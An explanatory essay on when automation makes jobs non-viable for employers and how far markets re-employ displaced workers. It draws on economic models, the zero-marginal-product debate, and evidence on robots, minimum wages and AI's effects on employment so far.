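# Jobs that automation makes non-viable, and whether to subsidise the workers who held them

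## What makes a job viable

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. It makes many goods cheaper but also ends jobs. Economists have long disagreed about what should happen to the people who held those jobs. Some would rely on market clearing, in which wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. Others want the government to pay, through a wage subsidy (public money given to an employer or worker only while the worker has a job), public employment, or an income with no duty to work. Evaluating these proposals first requires a way to tell when a job is no longer worthwhile for an employer.

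### The test

An employer deciding whether to buy one more hour of someone's work wants to know how much the hour will add to the value of output. Economists call that amount the marginal product. It depends on the situation as much as on the person. For example, the tenth cashier on a quiet afternoon may be as quick as the first and still add very little.

The employer has to cover the non-wage costs of employing someone, such as supervision, insurance, recruitment and training, out of the worker's marginal product. Recruitment and training cost the same however many hours the recruit goes on to work, as the blog post *Some economics of zero hours contracts*, on Utopia, You Are Standing In It, explains, citing the economist Walter Oi.

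What remains has to cover the wage floor, the lowest wage the employer can pay. A minimum-wage law may set the floor, or a union agreement, or the worker's own reservation wage, which is the lowest wage at which that person will take the job. Whichever is highest binds. A job is viable, then, if

marginal product − other costs of employment ≥ wage floor

and non-viable if it falls short, whether for a time or for good.

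For example, a supermarket cashier might bring in $20 an hour for the shop, with other costs of $2 an hour and a wage floor of $12. The shop can pay up to $18 without losing money, so the job is viable with $6 to spare. Pay settles between $12 and $18, depending on how hard shops compete for cashiers.

Now a machine becomes available that does the same work for $9 an hour, all costs included. The cashier is as fast and pleasant as before, but sending the cashier home for an hour would now cost the shop only the $9 to run the machine, instead of $20 in lost business. The marginal product of the cashier's hour has therefore dropped from $20 to $9. After subtracting the $2, the most the shop will pay a person is $7, which is $5 below the floor. The shop saves the same $5 an hour by switching, since a person costs at least $14 and the machine costs $9.

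Recent models of AI and labour contain the same ceiling. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which assumes perfect competition, the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI during the transition from one to the other. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) allows for people and AI being unequally good at the work. Where firms staffed only by people and firms run only by AI exist side by side, the model gives

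wage ÷ price of AI = best average product of the human firm ÷ best average product of the AI firm

so a worker who outperforms the machine can earn more than the machine costs, in proportion. That may still be too little. If the cashier got through half as much again as the machine in an hour, the shop would spend up to $13.50 on the cashier. After overheads that leaves $11.50, and the job misses the floor by 50 cents.

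### Four reasons a job can fail

Jobs fail this test for different reasons, and what a government should do, if anything, depends heavily on the reason.

One is a passing slump. Suppose customers cut back and the hour at the till brings in only $13 for a year or so. After overheads that leaves $11, a dollar under the floor, but the job will be worth having again once spending recovers. Cutting the job now and recreating it later costs money. *A new policy toolkit is needed* (Blanchard, Philippon and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) made this argument about restaurants in the COVID-19 pandemic. Distancing rules cut the number of customers a restaurant could seat, and if most restaurants failed, somebody would have to open new ones when the rules were lifted. In the paper's model, a firm with a temporary problem is worth keeping open if its shortfall in productivity is smaller than the cost of opening a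 replacement plus the fall in the shadow wage. The shadow wage is what society gives up when a person takes a job, which is little if that person would otherwise be idle. If a firm's productivity has fallen for good, only the fall in the shadow wage counts, because nobody will open a replacement.

A job can also be non-viable because the floor is too high. If the floor in the checkout example were $19, the job would disappear even if no machine could do it, although the shop would have paid $18 and somebody might have accepted that. Either lowering the floor by a dollar or adding a one-dollar subsidy would bring the job back. The case is less clear if the floor is the worker's own reservation wage, since the worker has turned the job down and may have good reasons.

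With the $9 machine, there is no recovery to wait for. A subsidy of $5 an hour would keep the cashier in the job today, but if the machine's cost falls to $6 next year, the gap becomes $8. The cashier may also be worth more than $7 elsewhere, in which case the subsidy would pay them to stay in a less valuable job. Cheaper borrowing, the standard response to a slump, is also a poor fit. In a speech, *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that higher unemployment in a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has slack, or idle capacity that more spending would put to use. Interest-rate policy might then be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, and Cook suggested that education and workforce policy could be better suited. She was warning about a possible future, since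 US unemployment was 4.3% at the time and she thought it was too soon to see effects across the economy as a whole.

In the worst case, the work is worth less than the worker's cost of living, so even if every legal minimum on pay were removed, the best wage on offer would not be enough to live on.

### Technological unemployment

John Maynard Keynes named technological unemployment in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when discoveries of ways to economise on labour outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, machines that replace cashiers cause no technological unemployment if new jobs for the cashiers appear as fast as the machines do. Keynes thought the problem was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight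 times as high within a century.

Cyclical unemployment, by contrast, comes from a fall in spending across the economy and ends when spending recovers. Frictional unemployment is the gap between jobs while people search and employers choose, and some of it exists even in the best years. Suitable vacancies exist for a cashier in frictional unemployment, but may not for one in technological unemployment, whose old job will not return when the economy recovers. Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from unemployment caused by slumps, as his biographer Robert Skidelsky points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012), and the tools he gave governments in his *General Theory* (1936) were for slumps. But the two can occur together. In the 1930 essay, Keynes blamed the troubles of the time partly on the speed of technical change and partly on a banking system that kept interest rates from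 falling fast enough.

He also hoped that people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. But if the cashier's $2 an hour in employment costs is really a fixed $80 a week spread over forty hours, a fifteen-hour week raises it to $5.33 an hour. The economist Arnold Kling concluded in Econlib's *Fixed Worker Costs and the Distribution of Leisure* (2011) that when each worker carries a high fixed cost, it does not pay to keep a large workforce on short hours. Until the workforce adapts, some people gain little leisure, while others get theirs through unemployment.

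### The dispute over "zero marginal product"

After the recession of 2008, economists disagreed about whether unemployment reflected a slump or something more lasting. By the middle of 2010, American output had recovered but employment had not. In Marginal Revolution's *Zero marginal product workers* (2010), Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued that if fewer people were now producing as much as before, the natural first estimate of what the laid-off workers had been adding was zero. Unemployment rates seemed to fit this explanation, since they were about 16% among people without a high-school diploma and quite low among the highly educated.

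Cowen and Jayme Lemke soon conceded that these workers' productivity might not be literally zero, but held that it was "lower than the cost of training, employing, and insuring them" (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Cowen and Lemke, on employment*, 2011). On their account, firms had not tried to identify their least useful employees during the boom, but the recession forced them to.

Scott Sumner, another economist, calculated the loss differently, in a passage that Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sumner and Krugman on zero MP workers* (2011). Employment had fallen by about 5% in two and a half years and output by only 0.7%. But productivity normally grows at about 2% a year, so with steady employment output should have risen by roughly 5%. The loss of the missing workers had therefore reduced output by more than 5%, about what one would expect if they were as productive as everyone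 else. Sumner suspected that they were less productive than average, but saw no reason to start by assuming that they produced nothing. Cowen answered that nobody should take trend growth for granted in a crisis, and that output per hour had risen at annual rates as high as 8.4% in 2009, which looked to him like the result of firms shedding weak workers. His claim about zero-MP workers was also narrower than it sounded, since in his own illustration it covered 2% of the labour force.

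Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, objected in Bet On It's *Keynesianism as a ZMP Story* that as long as a worker produces something, some wage is low enough to make hiring that worker profitable. He reckoned that a 5–10% fall in real labour costs would quickly return unemployment to 4%.

That argument leaves out costs other than the wage, as Dourado points out in *Caplan on the ZMP hypothesis*. Managing an employee costs a firm something whatever the employee earns. Suppose a checkout worker adds $1.50 an hour but costs $2 an hour to supervise. The shop loses 50 cents an hour even if the worker is paid nothing, so the worker is unemployable there despite having a positive marginal product and perfectly flexible wages.

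Caplan replied on Econlib that employers in poor countries profitably hire workers far less productive than low-skilled Americans, and those employers have to manage people too. This is a good point, but it proves less than Caplan wanted. The cost of supervision is mostly supervisors' wages, so supervision is cheap where wages are low, and the wage floor is low there as well. Kling, replying on Econlib (2011), granted that the comparison ruled out the word "zero", but an American's marginal product could still be well below American wages.

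The rest of Caplan's list is harder to answer. Low-skilled Americans had clearly been productive a few years earlier, and it was hard to see how that could have changed so fast. If demand was what had changed, then "zero marginal product" was a new label for an ordinary slump. Their money wages had not fallen, so the textbook remedy of a wage cut had not yet been tried. And it was easy to imagine useful work for them, such as housekeeping and driving for the better-off. Another economist, Don Boudreaux, argued more generally that even the least skilled worker can produce something of value. Kling, in the same Econlib post, replied that entrepreneurs have to discover what that something is, which takes time. When the plans for a building turn out to have a serious flaw, even a skilled crew stands idle until someone draws new ones.

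The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggested. Kling, in Econlib's *More on ZMP* (2011), proposed reading "zero marginal product" as "too little value to be worth the expense of hiring" and supervising, which is close to the viability test. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011) that nobody is useless in all circumstances and that firms could employ more people if they had more skilled supervisors. Caplan, also on Econlib, agreed with both remarks but still denied that the share of healthy adults in this position had grown much since unemployment was last at 5%. Kling thought the internet might have been increasing that share for fifteen years while bubbles hid the increase.

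Later evidence has mostly favoured Caplan. *Making Do with Less* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2016) examined the output of individual workers at one large technology services company between 2006 and 2010. Productivity rose by 5.4% during the recession. According to *Do Workers Work Harder During Economic Downturns* (2013), an NBER digest of the research, at least 85% of that rise came from employees producing more than before, and the workers who left were no worse than those who stayed. Effort rose most where local unemployment rose most. So output can hold up after layoffs even when the workers who left were useful, which undercuts Cowen's opening inference. However, the study covered only one company, which was probably not a typical employer of people without a diploma.

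The national figures are more informative about them. Their unemployment rate, 16% when Cowen and Lemke wrote, had fallen to 5.3% by the last quarter of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates for people 25 years and over, by educational attainment*. That was lower than the 6.4% the Bureau recorded in January 2000. Most of the people in that 16% cannot have been permanently unemployable. Cowen had allowed for this in 2010, remarking that a firm opening a new building suddenly needs the extra janitor. But the rate omits anyone who has given up looking for work, and both Cowen and Caplan expected that group to include some zero-product workers.

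Cowen has since come to worry more about better-paid workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen told a conference in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs. He named lawyers and consultants, ahead of truck drivers and factory workers, as the people who might lose.

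## How automation makes low-skill jobs non-viable

A machine rarely does everything a worker does. A warehouse that buys robots to move its shelves may still need people to pick goods off them, and a bank that installs cash machines may keep its tellers for other work. Economists who want to know which workers lose out therefore study the separate tasks that make up a job.

### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of how automation affects demand for labour. Production consists of tasks, and employers assign each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which is called the displacement effect. Under the productivity effect, automation also lowers costs, so customers can buy more, and employers want more people for the tasks that machines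 cannot do. Under the reinstatement effect, demand for labour rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as when the internet created work for web designers.

Suppose that everything a small economy produces takes ten tasks, each of which always accounts for a tenth of the value of output. Twenty low-skill workers do four of the tasks and skilled workers do the other six. Output is worth $1,000 an hour, so the low-skill workers share $400 and earn $20 each. In general,

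low-skill pay = low-skill share of tasks × output ÷ number of low-skill workers

Now a machine takes over one of the four low-skill tasks. If output stayed at $1,000, the twenty workers would share $300 and earn $15 each. To get them back to $20, output would have to grow by a third, to $1,333. Low-skill pay therefore falls if

output after ÷ output before < share of tasks before ÷ share of tasks after

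Output grows, partly because the machine is cheaper and partly because the displaced workers now add to output in their three remaining tasks. The table shows the results for machines at different prices. The results rest on three assumptions: employers can hire any number of machines at a fixed price, machines can do only this one task, and pay adjusts until all twenty workers have jobs.

| Cost of machine for one hour of a person's work | Output per hour | Low-skill pay per hour |
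|---|---|---|
| No machine | $1,000 | $20.00 |
| $16.50 | $1,124 | $16.87 |
| $10.00 | $1,189 | $17.83 |
| $5.00 | $1,284 | $19.26 |
| $2.00 | $1,422 | $21.32 |

Every machine in the table takes the same task from the same people, so the displacement effect is the same for each, but the productivity effect grows as the machine gets cheaper. At $16.50, the machine is barely cheaper than a worker earning $16.87, so the savings do little to offset the loss of the task, and pay drops by 16%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. Only a machine that costs less than about $3.56 leaves low-skill workers better off than before. Pay falls most when the machine is just cheap enough to take the whole task. A machine costing $19 would do less harm than the $16.50 one, but only because workers could keep part of the task by accepting $19.

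A wage floor turns some of the loss into unemployment. If the floor is $18 an hour and the machine costs $16.50, employers want only about eighteen of the twenty workers, because hiring the other two would no longer add $18 an hour in any task.

Average and marginal product, which people often confuse, move in opposite directions in this example. With the $16.50 machine, output per low-skill worker rises from $50 to $56, while the marginal product of those workers falls from $20 to $16.87. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, stress that the two need not move together and that automation widens the gap between them. The gain here goes to skilled workers, whose pay rises by 12%, and workers as a whole end up slightly ahead. If machines were scarce, so that extra demand drove up their price, more of the gain would go to machine owners and workers as a whole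 could lose.

A new task could undo the damage if low-skill workers did it. With an eleventh task, their share would rise from three tasks in ten to four in eleven, and they would earn about $20.44 even if output stayed at $1,124. If skilled workers did the new task instead, the low-skill share would fall further, to three in eleven.

Automation first helped and then hurt weavers in Britain's cotton industry. As Acemoglu and Johnson recount, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Yarn became so cheap that demand for weavers rose sharply, and many former spinners took up the handloom. Then power looms mechanised weaving too. Handloom weavers had few other options, and their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. New tasks for labour did not become widespread until after about 1850, too late for most of these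 weavers.

### Why routine work went first

The model explains what happens once a machine can do a task, but not which tasks machines can do. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane answered that question for the computers of the late twentieth century in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). A conventional computer follows instructions that a programmer has written in advance, so it can take over a task only if somebody can state the rules for doing it. Autor, Levy and Murnane called such tasks routine. They include bookkeeping, sorting records and repeating the same movement on an assembly line. As computing became cheaper, employers had more reason to automate these tasks.

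Computers could not take over two other kinds of work. The first included managing a team and devising a legal argument, where computers made workers more productive. The second included cleaning a hotel room and driving a truck through traffic, which most adults can learn to do but nobody could reduce to rules. The researchers combined official ratings of what each American occupation involved with census data from 1960 to 1998, and found that routine work shrank fastest in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimated that the change in tasks could account for about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

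Many people doing routine work were clerks and machine operators, who earned more than cleaners and less than managers. Automation therefore reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor calculated that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. The jobs that grew were at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

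For people without a degree, this meant losing some of the best jobs open to them. Low-paid service jobs remained, but former clerks and machinists now competed for them. In the ten-task example, the same competition lowers pay for the three tasks the machine cannot do. Automation can therefore push a cleaner's pay closer to the wage floor even if machines do none of the cleaning.

### Robots, wages and inequality

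In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how industrial robots displaced workers by comparing 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and from how fast those industries had adopted robots in Europe. An area with many car plants therefore counted as highly exposed, whatever its own employers decided. They used this prediction rather than the number of robots in each area because a factory might buy robots when local business was booming or when it was in trouble, and either condition would itself affect jobs.

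Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. After allowing for the benefit that other areas get from cheaper goods, they estimate that the national falls were 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The national estimates depend on their model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local comparison.

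Results from elsewhere were less bleak. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), a study of 17 countries, found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that business services in Germany gained about as many jobs as manufacturing lost. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a new occupation, and manufacturing lost jobs entirely because factories hired fewer young people. The American estimate therefore doesn't apply everywhere. Unions, training and the goods a country exports could all affect the outcome.

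Studies that compare firms with and without robots can also make robots look good for employment even when robots reduce it overall. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that French manufacturers that bought robots went on to employ more people. But these firms were taking business from competitors, whose employment fell, and the industry as a whole lost jobs.

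Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth. It estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken since 1980, using the group's concentration in routine jobs and the fall in labour's share of income in the industries where it worked. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. This relationship accounted for 50–70% of the changes in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016, a period in which real pay for men without a high-school diploma fell by about 15%. A fall in labour's share is only indirect evidence of automation, but the relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for other causes, such as weaker unions and greater market power.

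Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), attributed 52% of the growth in inequality between groups to automation. It also explained why employers may automate even when society gains little. Suppose a factory pays $30 an hour to someone who could earn only $20 elsewhere. A machine that costs $25 an hour saves the factory $5 an hour, but it uses $5 an hour more in resources than the worker's time is worth in the next-best job. Well-paid jobs for people without degrees are an obvious target, and the paper attributed about a fifth of automation's effect on inequality to workers losing pay above what they could earn elsewhere.

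### When the minimum wage rises

A higher minimum wage can make an existing machine worth buying. Suppose a machine does an hour of a person's work for $16.50, and employing the person costs $2 an hour on top of the wage. At a minimum wage of $12, the person costs $14 and keeps the job. At $15, the person costs $17, and the machine is cheaper. Lowering the minimum wage back to $12 may not restore the job, because once the employer has bought the machine, only its running costs matter.

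In *People versus machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 to test whether raising the minimum wage leads employers to automate low-skilled jobs. They classed jobs as automatable if they involved a lot of routine work, and compared states and years with different minimum wages. A $1 rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable by about 0.4 percentage points. Low-skilled people in those jobs also became more likely to be out of work afterwards, and older workers in manufacturing did particularly badly. The average effect is small, and the data don't show whether employers installed machines, so Lordan and Neumark inferred automation from the kind of job that disappeared.

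Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found a similar pattern in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). After minimum-wage rises, employers cut low-paid jobs made up of routine mental tasks, such as a cashier's, but not low-paid manual jobs. Employment in other low-wage jobs grew, so few people were left without work, although those who had held the routine jobs fell behind on pay. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), a well-known study by Doruk Cengiz and colleagues, covered 138 state-level increases and found that the total number of low-wage jobs barely changed over the next five years. Aaronson and Phelan's results help to reconcile this with the automation findings, because the total can stay steady while the mix of jobs changes.

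The link between higher minimum wages and automation has been weaker where researchers could observe the machines directly. In *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022), Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda followed McDonald's restaurants through the American minimum-wage rises of 2016 to 2020. Restaurants facing a higher minimum were no quicker to install touch-screen ordering, but they did raise the price of a Big Mac. One state's wage law may have little effect on a chain's decision to install screens if it is installing the same ones everywhere.

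The larger response to higher low-skill wages may come from the companies that design machines. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in *Induced Automation* (2021), linked machinery makers' patents to wages in the countries where they sell. When low-skill wages were 1% higher, these companies filed 2–5% more automation patents. One state's minimum wage would hardly affect a global machinery market, but a lasting rise in low-skill pay across large economies could, and employers everywhere could then buy the resulting machines. Studies that track jobs for a few years after a wage increase cannot detect this effect.

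### What AI has done to employment so far

Generative AI produces text, images and computer code. Developers train it on examples, so programmers do not have to write down the rules for a task. It can therefore do some work that Autor, Levy and Murnane thought was safe from automation, much of it in offices.

The most closely watched evidence of language models' effect on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment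 in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025, the last month covered by the paper's original version.

Older workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of mass job loss. Employment at these firms rose by 6% overall and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers are hiring fewer young people, much as German factories did when they introduced robots, but are not dismissing them at a higher rate. Base pay has hardly changed.

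The details fit the task model quite well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason is that AI has learned the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new recruit offers. Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

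The pattern remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations. Exposed workers include bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people less in these occupations. But the payroll data are a poor guide to the lowest-paid jobs, because the main sample leaves out part-time staff and contains too few shops, hotels and restaurants.

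How much of the shortfall is due to AI is uncertain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9%. That adjustment may remove the effects of other problems facing young graduates, such as pandemic-disrupted schooling, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what people learn in college. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Their decline may therefore partly be a return to normal. But that cannot explain all of it, because by late 2022 these occupations were back at their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and they kept falling for more than three years.

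ADP's clients are also not typical employers. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it fell by only 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates are negative, but the national effect in those years was probably much smaller than 13%.

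Researchers in Denmark can test the effects of AI differently, because they can find out which workplaces actually use it. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, from software developers to office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their original paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out any larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time on average. Its successor, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), has data to December 2024 and answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. It also finds no effect and rules out any larger than 2%, even for people who use chatbots daily.

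The Danish study does find fewer young people in several exposed occupations, as in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots. The study estimates that adoption by employers could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-percentage-point fall in young workers' share of these jobs. It also finds signs of reinstatement. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promote AI have taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere.

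These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies compare different things. The American study compares occupations, so its results also reflect changes in exposed occupations since 2022 that are unrelated to AI. The Danish study compares workplaces within an occupation, which removes those other causes but can also remove some of AI's effect. If employers everywhere put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, those that have adopted it will look no different from those that have not. Adopters are also hard to separate from non-adopters, since about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work. The Danish records stop in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the more capable systems that came later.

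Newer studies of firms also point to changes in who gets hired more than to a fall in total employment. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, examined 154 million employment records from 41 countries. To separate the effect of AI from a firm's own circumstances, they looked at foreign branches of companies that had adopted it. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce in these branches, mainly because the branches hired more senior staff. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, while firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as other firms do. However, the French robot study suggests that adopters may grow at their competitors' expense, so steady employment at adopters doesn't rule out job losses elsewhere.

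*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates by the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. It compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, because unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer. This does not contradict the payroll study, because someone who fails to get an office job and waits tables instead is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. That person may also be competing with someone who has no degree.

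Overall, the evidence suggests that AI is making some office jobs harder to enter, though nobody has yet measured the effect well. The evidence does not show that AI has made large numbers of low-skill jobs non-viable, and AI still cannot do most cleaning, caring and kitchen work.

### The falling price of AI

That evidence is based on past AI prices, and prices are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

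As at the supermarket checkout, the machine's cost sets a ceiling on pay, and the ceiling falls as the machine gets cheaper. Consider a clerk who processes insurance claims. The wage floor is $12 an hour, and the other costs of employing the clerk are $2 an hour. An AI system can do an hour of the clerk's work for $40 of computing, plus $5 for someone to check the results. The employer would therefore pay the clerk at most $43 an hour ($45 minus the $2 of other costs), which is well above the wage floor, so the job is still viable. If computing costs fall by 47% a quarter and checking costs stay the same, the ceiling drops as follows.

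| Time | Computing | Checking | Most the employer will pay the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $40.00 | $5 | $43.00 |
| After 3 months | $21.20 | $5 | $24.20 |
| After 6 months | $11.24 | $5 | $14.24 |
| After 9 months | $5.96 | $5 | $8.96 |
| After 12 months | $3.16 | $5 | $6.16 |

The job becomes non-viable between the sixth and ninth months. A clerk earning $14 would notice nothing for most of the first six months, because the ceiling is still above that wage, so employment figures can look reassuring until shortly before a job disappears.

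The job would become non-viable within a year even if prices fell more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of roughly five- to tenfold a year, and at fivefold the ceiling would reach $11 after twelve months. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on their article that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, so some of the fall may reflect subsidy instead of better technology.

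The cost of checking matters much more. If it were $15 an hour instead of $5, the clerk's ceiling could never fall below $13, and the job would remain viable even if computing were free. Test scores don't reflect this cost, because nobody has to correct a wrong test answer before it reaches a customer. Where errors cost little or are easy to spot, the ceiling can fall a long way. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that firms replacing paid labour with AI spent $1 on AI for every $20 to $25 they had spent on the labour. At that ratio, a firm would pay a person at most $1 for work that used to cost it $20. *Payrolls to Prompts* cautions that these are substitutions within firms, and that demand for labour across the economy could still rise.

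Physical work is further protected because a robot that cleans hotel rooms would need not only computing but also motors, sensors and repairs, to which Epoch AI's 13-fold figure does not apply. Cheaper AI could make such a robot possible, but its price would then fall only as fast as the price of machinery. On current trends, the ceiling on a clerk's pay should therefore fall sooner and faster than the ceiling on a cleaner's, and the cleaner's wage is at greater risk from displaced clerks looking for work than from robots.

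## How far the market finds new work for displaced workers

When automation makes a job non-viable, the worker may find another. Four centuries ago, about 95% of people in what are now the rich countries worked in farming. That share has fallen to about 2% without leaving the other 93% unemployed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cites this record in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, an essay written during the slow recovery from the 2008 recession. Economists who favour market clearing expect displaced cashiers and clerks to find new work in much the same way.

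The argument that lower prices increase spending and so create jobs dates back to at least 1695, when John Cary wrote in a pamphlet that "Cheapness creates Expense, and gives fresh Employments" (quoted in *A questão da maquinaria em Ricardo, Marx e Wicksell*, a history of the debate by Acypreste and Mollo, 2021). Economists in the early nineteenth century developed the idea into what Karl Marx later called the compensation theory, which holds that market forces make up for jobs lost to machines.

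### Routes back to work

The best-known route runs through prices. In 1821 the economist J. R. McCulloch argued that machinery makes goods cheaper, customers buy more of them, and producers take on workers again to meet the demand, according to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019). Whether a trade can take back everyone it dismissed depends on how much more its customers buy:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (sales after ÷ sales before) ÷ (output per worker after ÷ output per worker before)

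David Ricardo used stockings as an example in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If each worker can make four times as many stockings but customers buy only twice as many, the trade needs half its old workforce.

Workers displaced by automation may still find work elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten hot dogs in buns. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same thirty units can make fifteen hot dogs in buns. People can then eat 50% more, and five units of labour have to move from making hot dogs to making buns.

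Many former cotton spinners moved into handloom weaving, which employed 108,000 people in Britain in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806, according to Acemoglu and Johnson.

Bank tellers are weaker evidence than they seem that jobs survive automation. Their number in the United States rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread. But the labour force grew faster, as readers of the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in comments he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*. One reader estimated from a graph that teller jobs grew about 5% a year in the 1970s and only 0.6% a year afterwards. Many people who might once have become tellers had to find work elsewhere.

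If employers don't cut their prices, the savings become profits. Owners then spend or invest the money, which pays somebody to produce whatever they buy. Ricardo long believed that this would create enough work to replace what was lost. The capital that had employed the stocking workers still existed, he reasoned, and its owners would hire people to make something else in order to earn a return on it.

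How many people a buyer's spending employs depends on what he buys. Ricardo compared two ways for a rich man to spend £10,000. If he buys furniture and carriages, he employs the people who make them. If he buys food and clothing and gives them to servants, he employs about as many people to produce these goods, plus the servants. He may also buy imports or more machines. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* raises the more basic objection that in the long run firms invest only in response to demand. If displaced workers have stopped spending, firms may not invest enough to rehire them.

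Building the machines also creates jobs, but rarely as many as the machines eliminate. Marx observed that building a machine employs, at best, fewer people than the machine displaces, and that jobs for mechanics do not compensate wallpaper makers who have lost theirs. In the supermarket example, the machine costs $9 an hour and replaces a cashier who costs at least $14. Even if the whole $9 went to mechanics who cost as much as the cashier, it would pay for less than two-thirds of an hour of their work.

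If people are still out of work after all this, they compete for jobs, and wages fall until it is profitable to hire them. This process does not depend on what customers or owners choose to buy, so the case for market clearing relies on it more than on any other. It fails where a wage floor stops wages from falling far enough, or where the other costs of employing someone exceed the value of what that person produces.

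Lastly, new tasks may appear, which is called the reinstatement effect. Over the long run, this has probably helped workers more than any other route, though new tasks came too late for most handloom weavers.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

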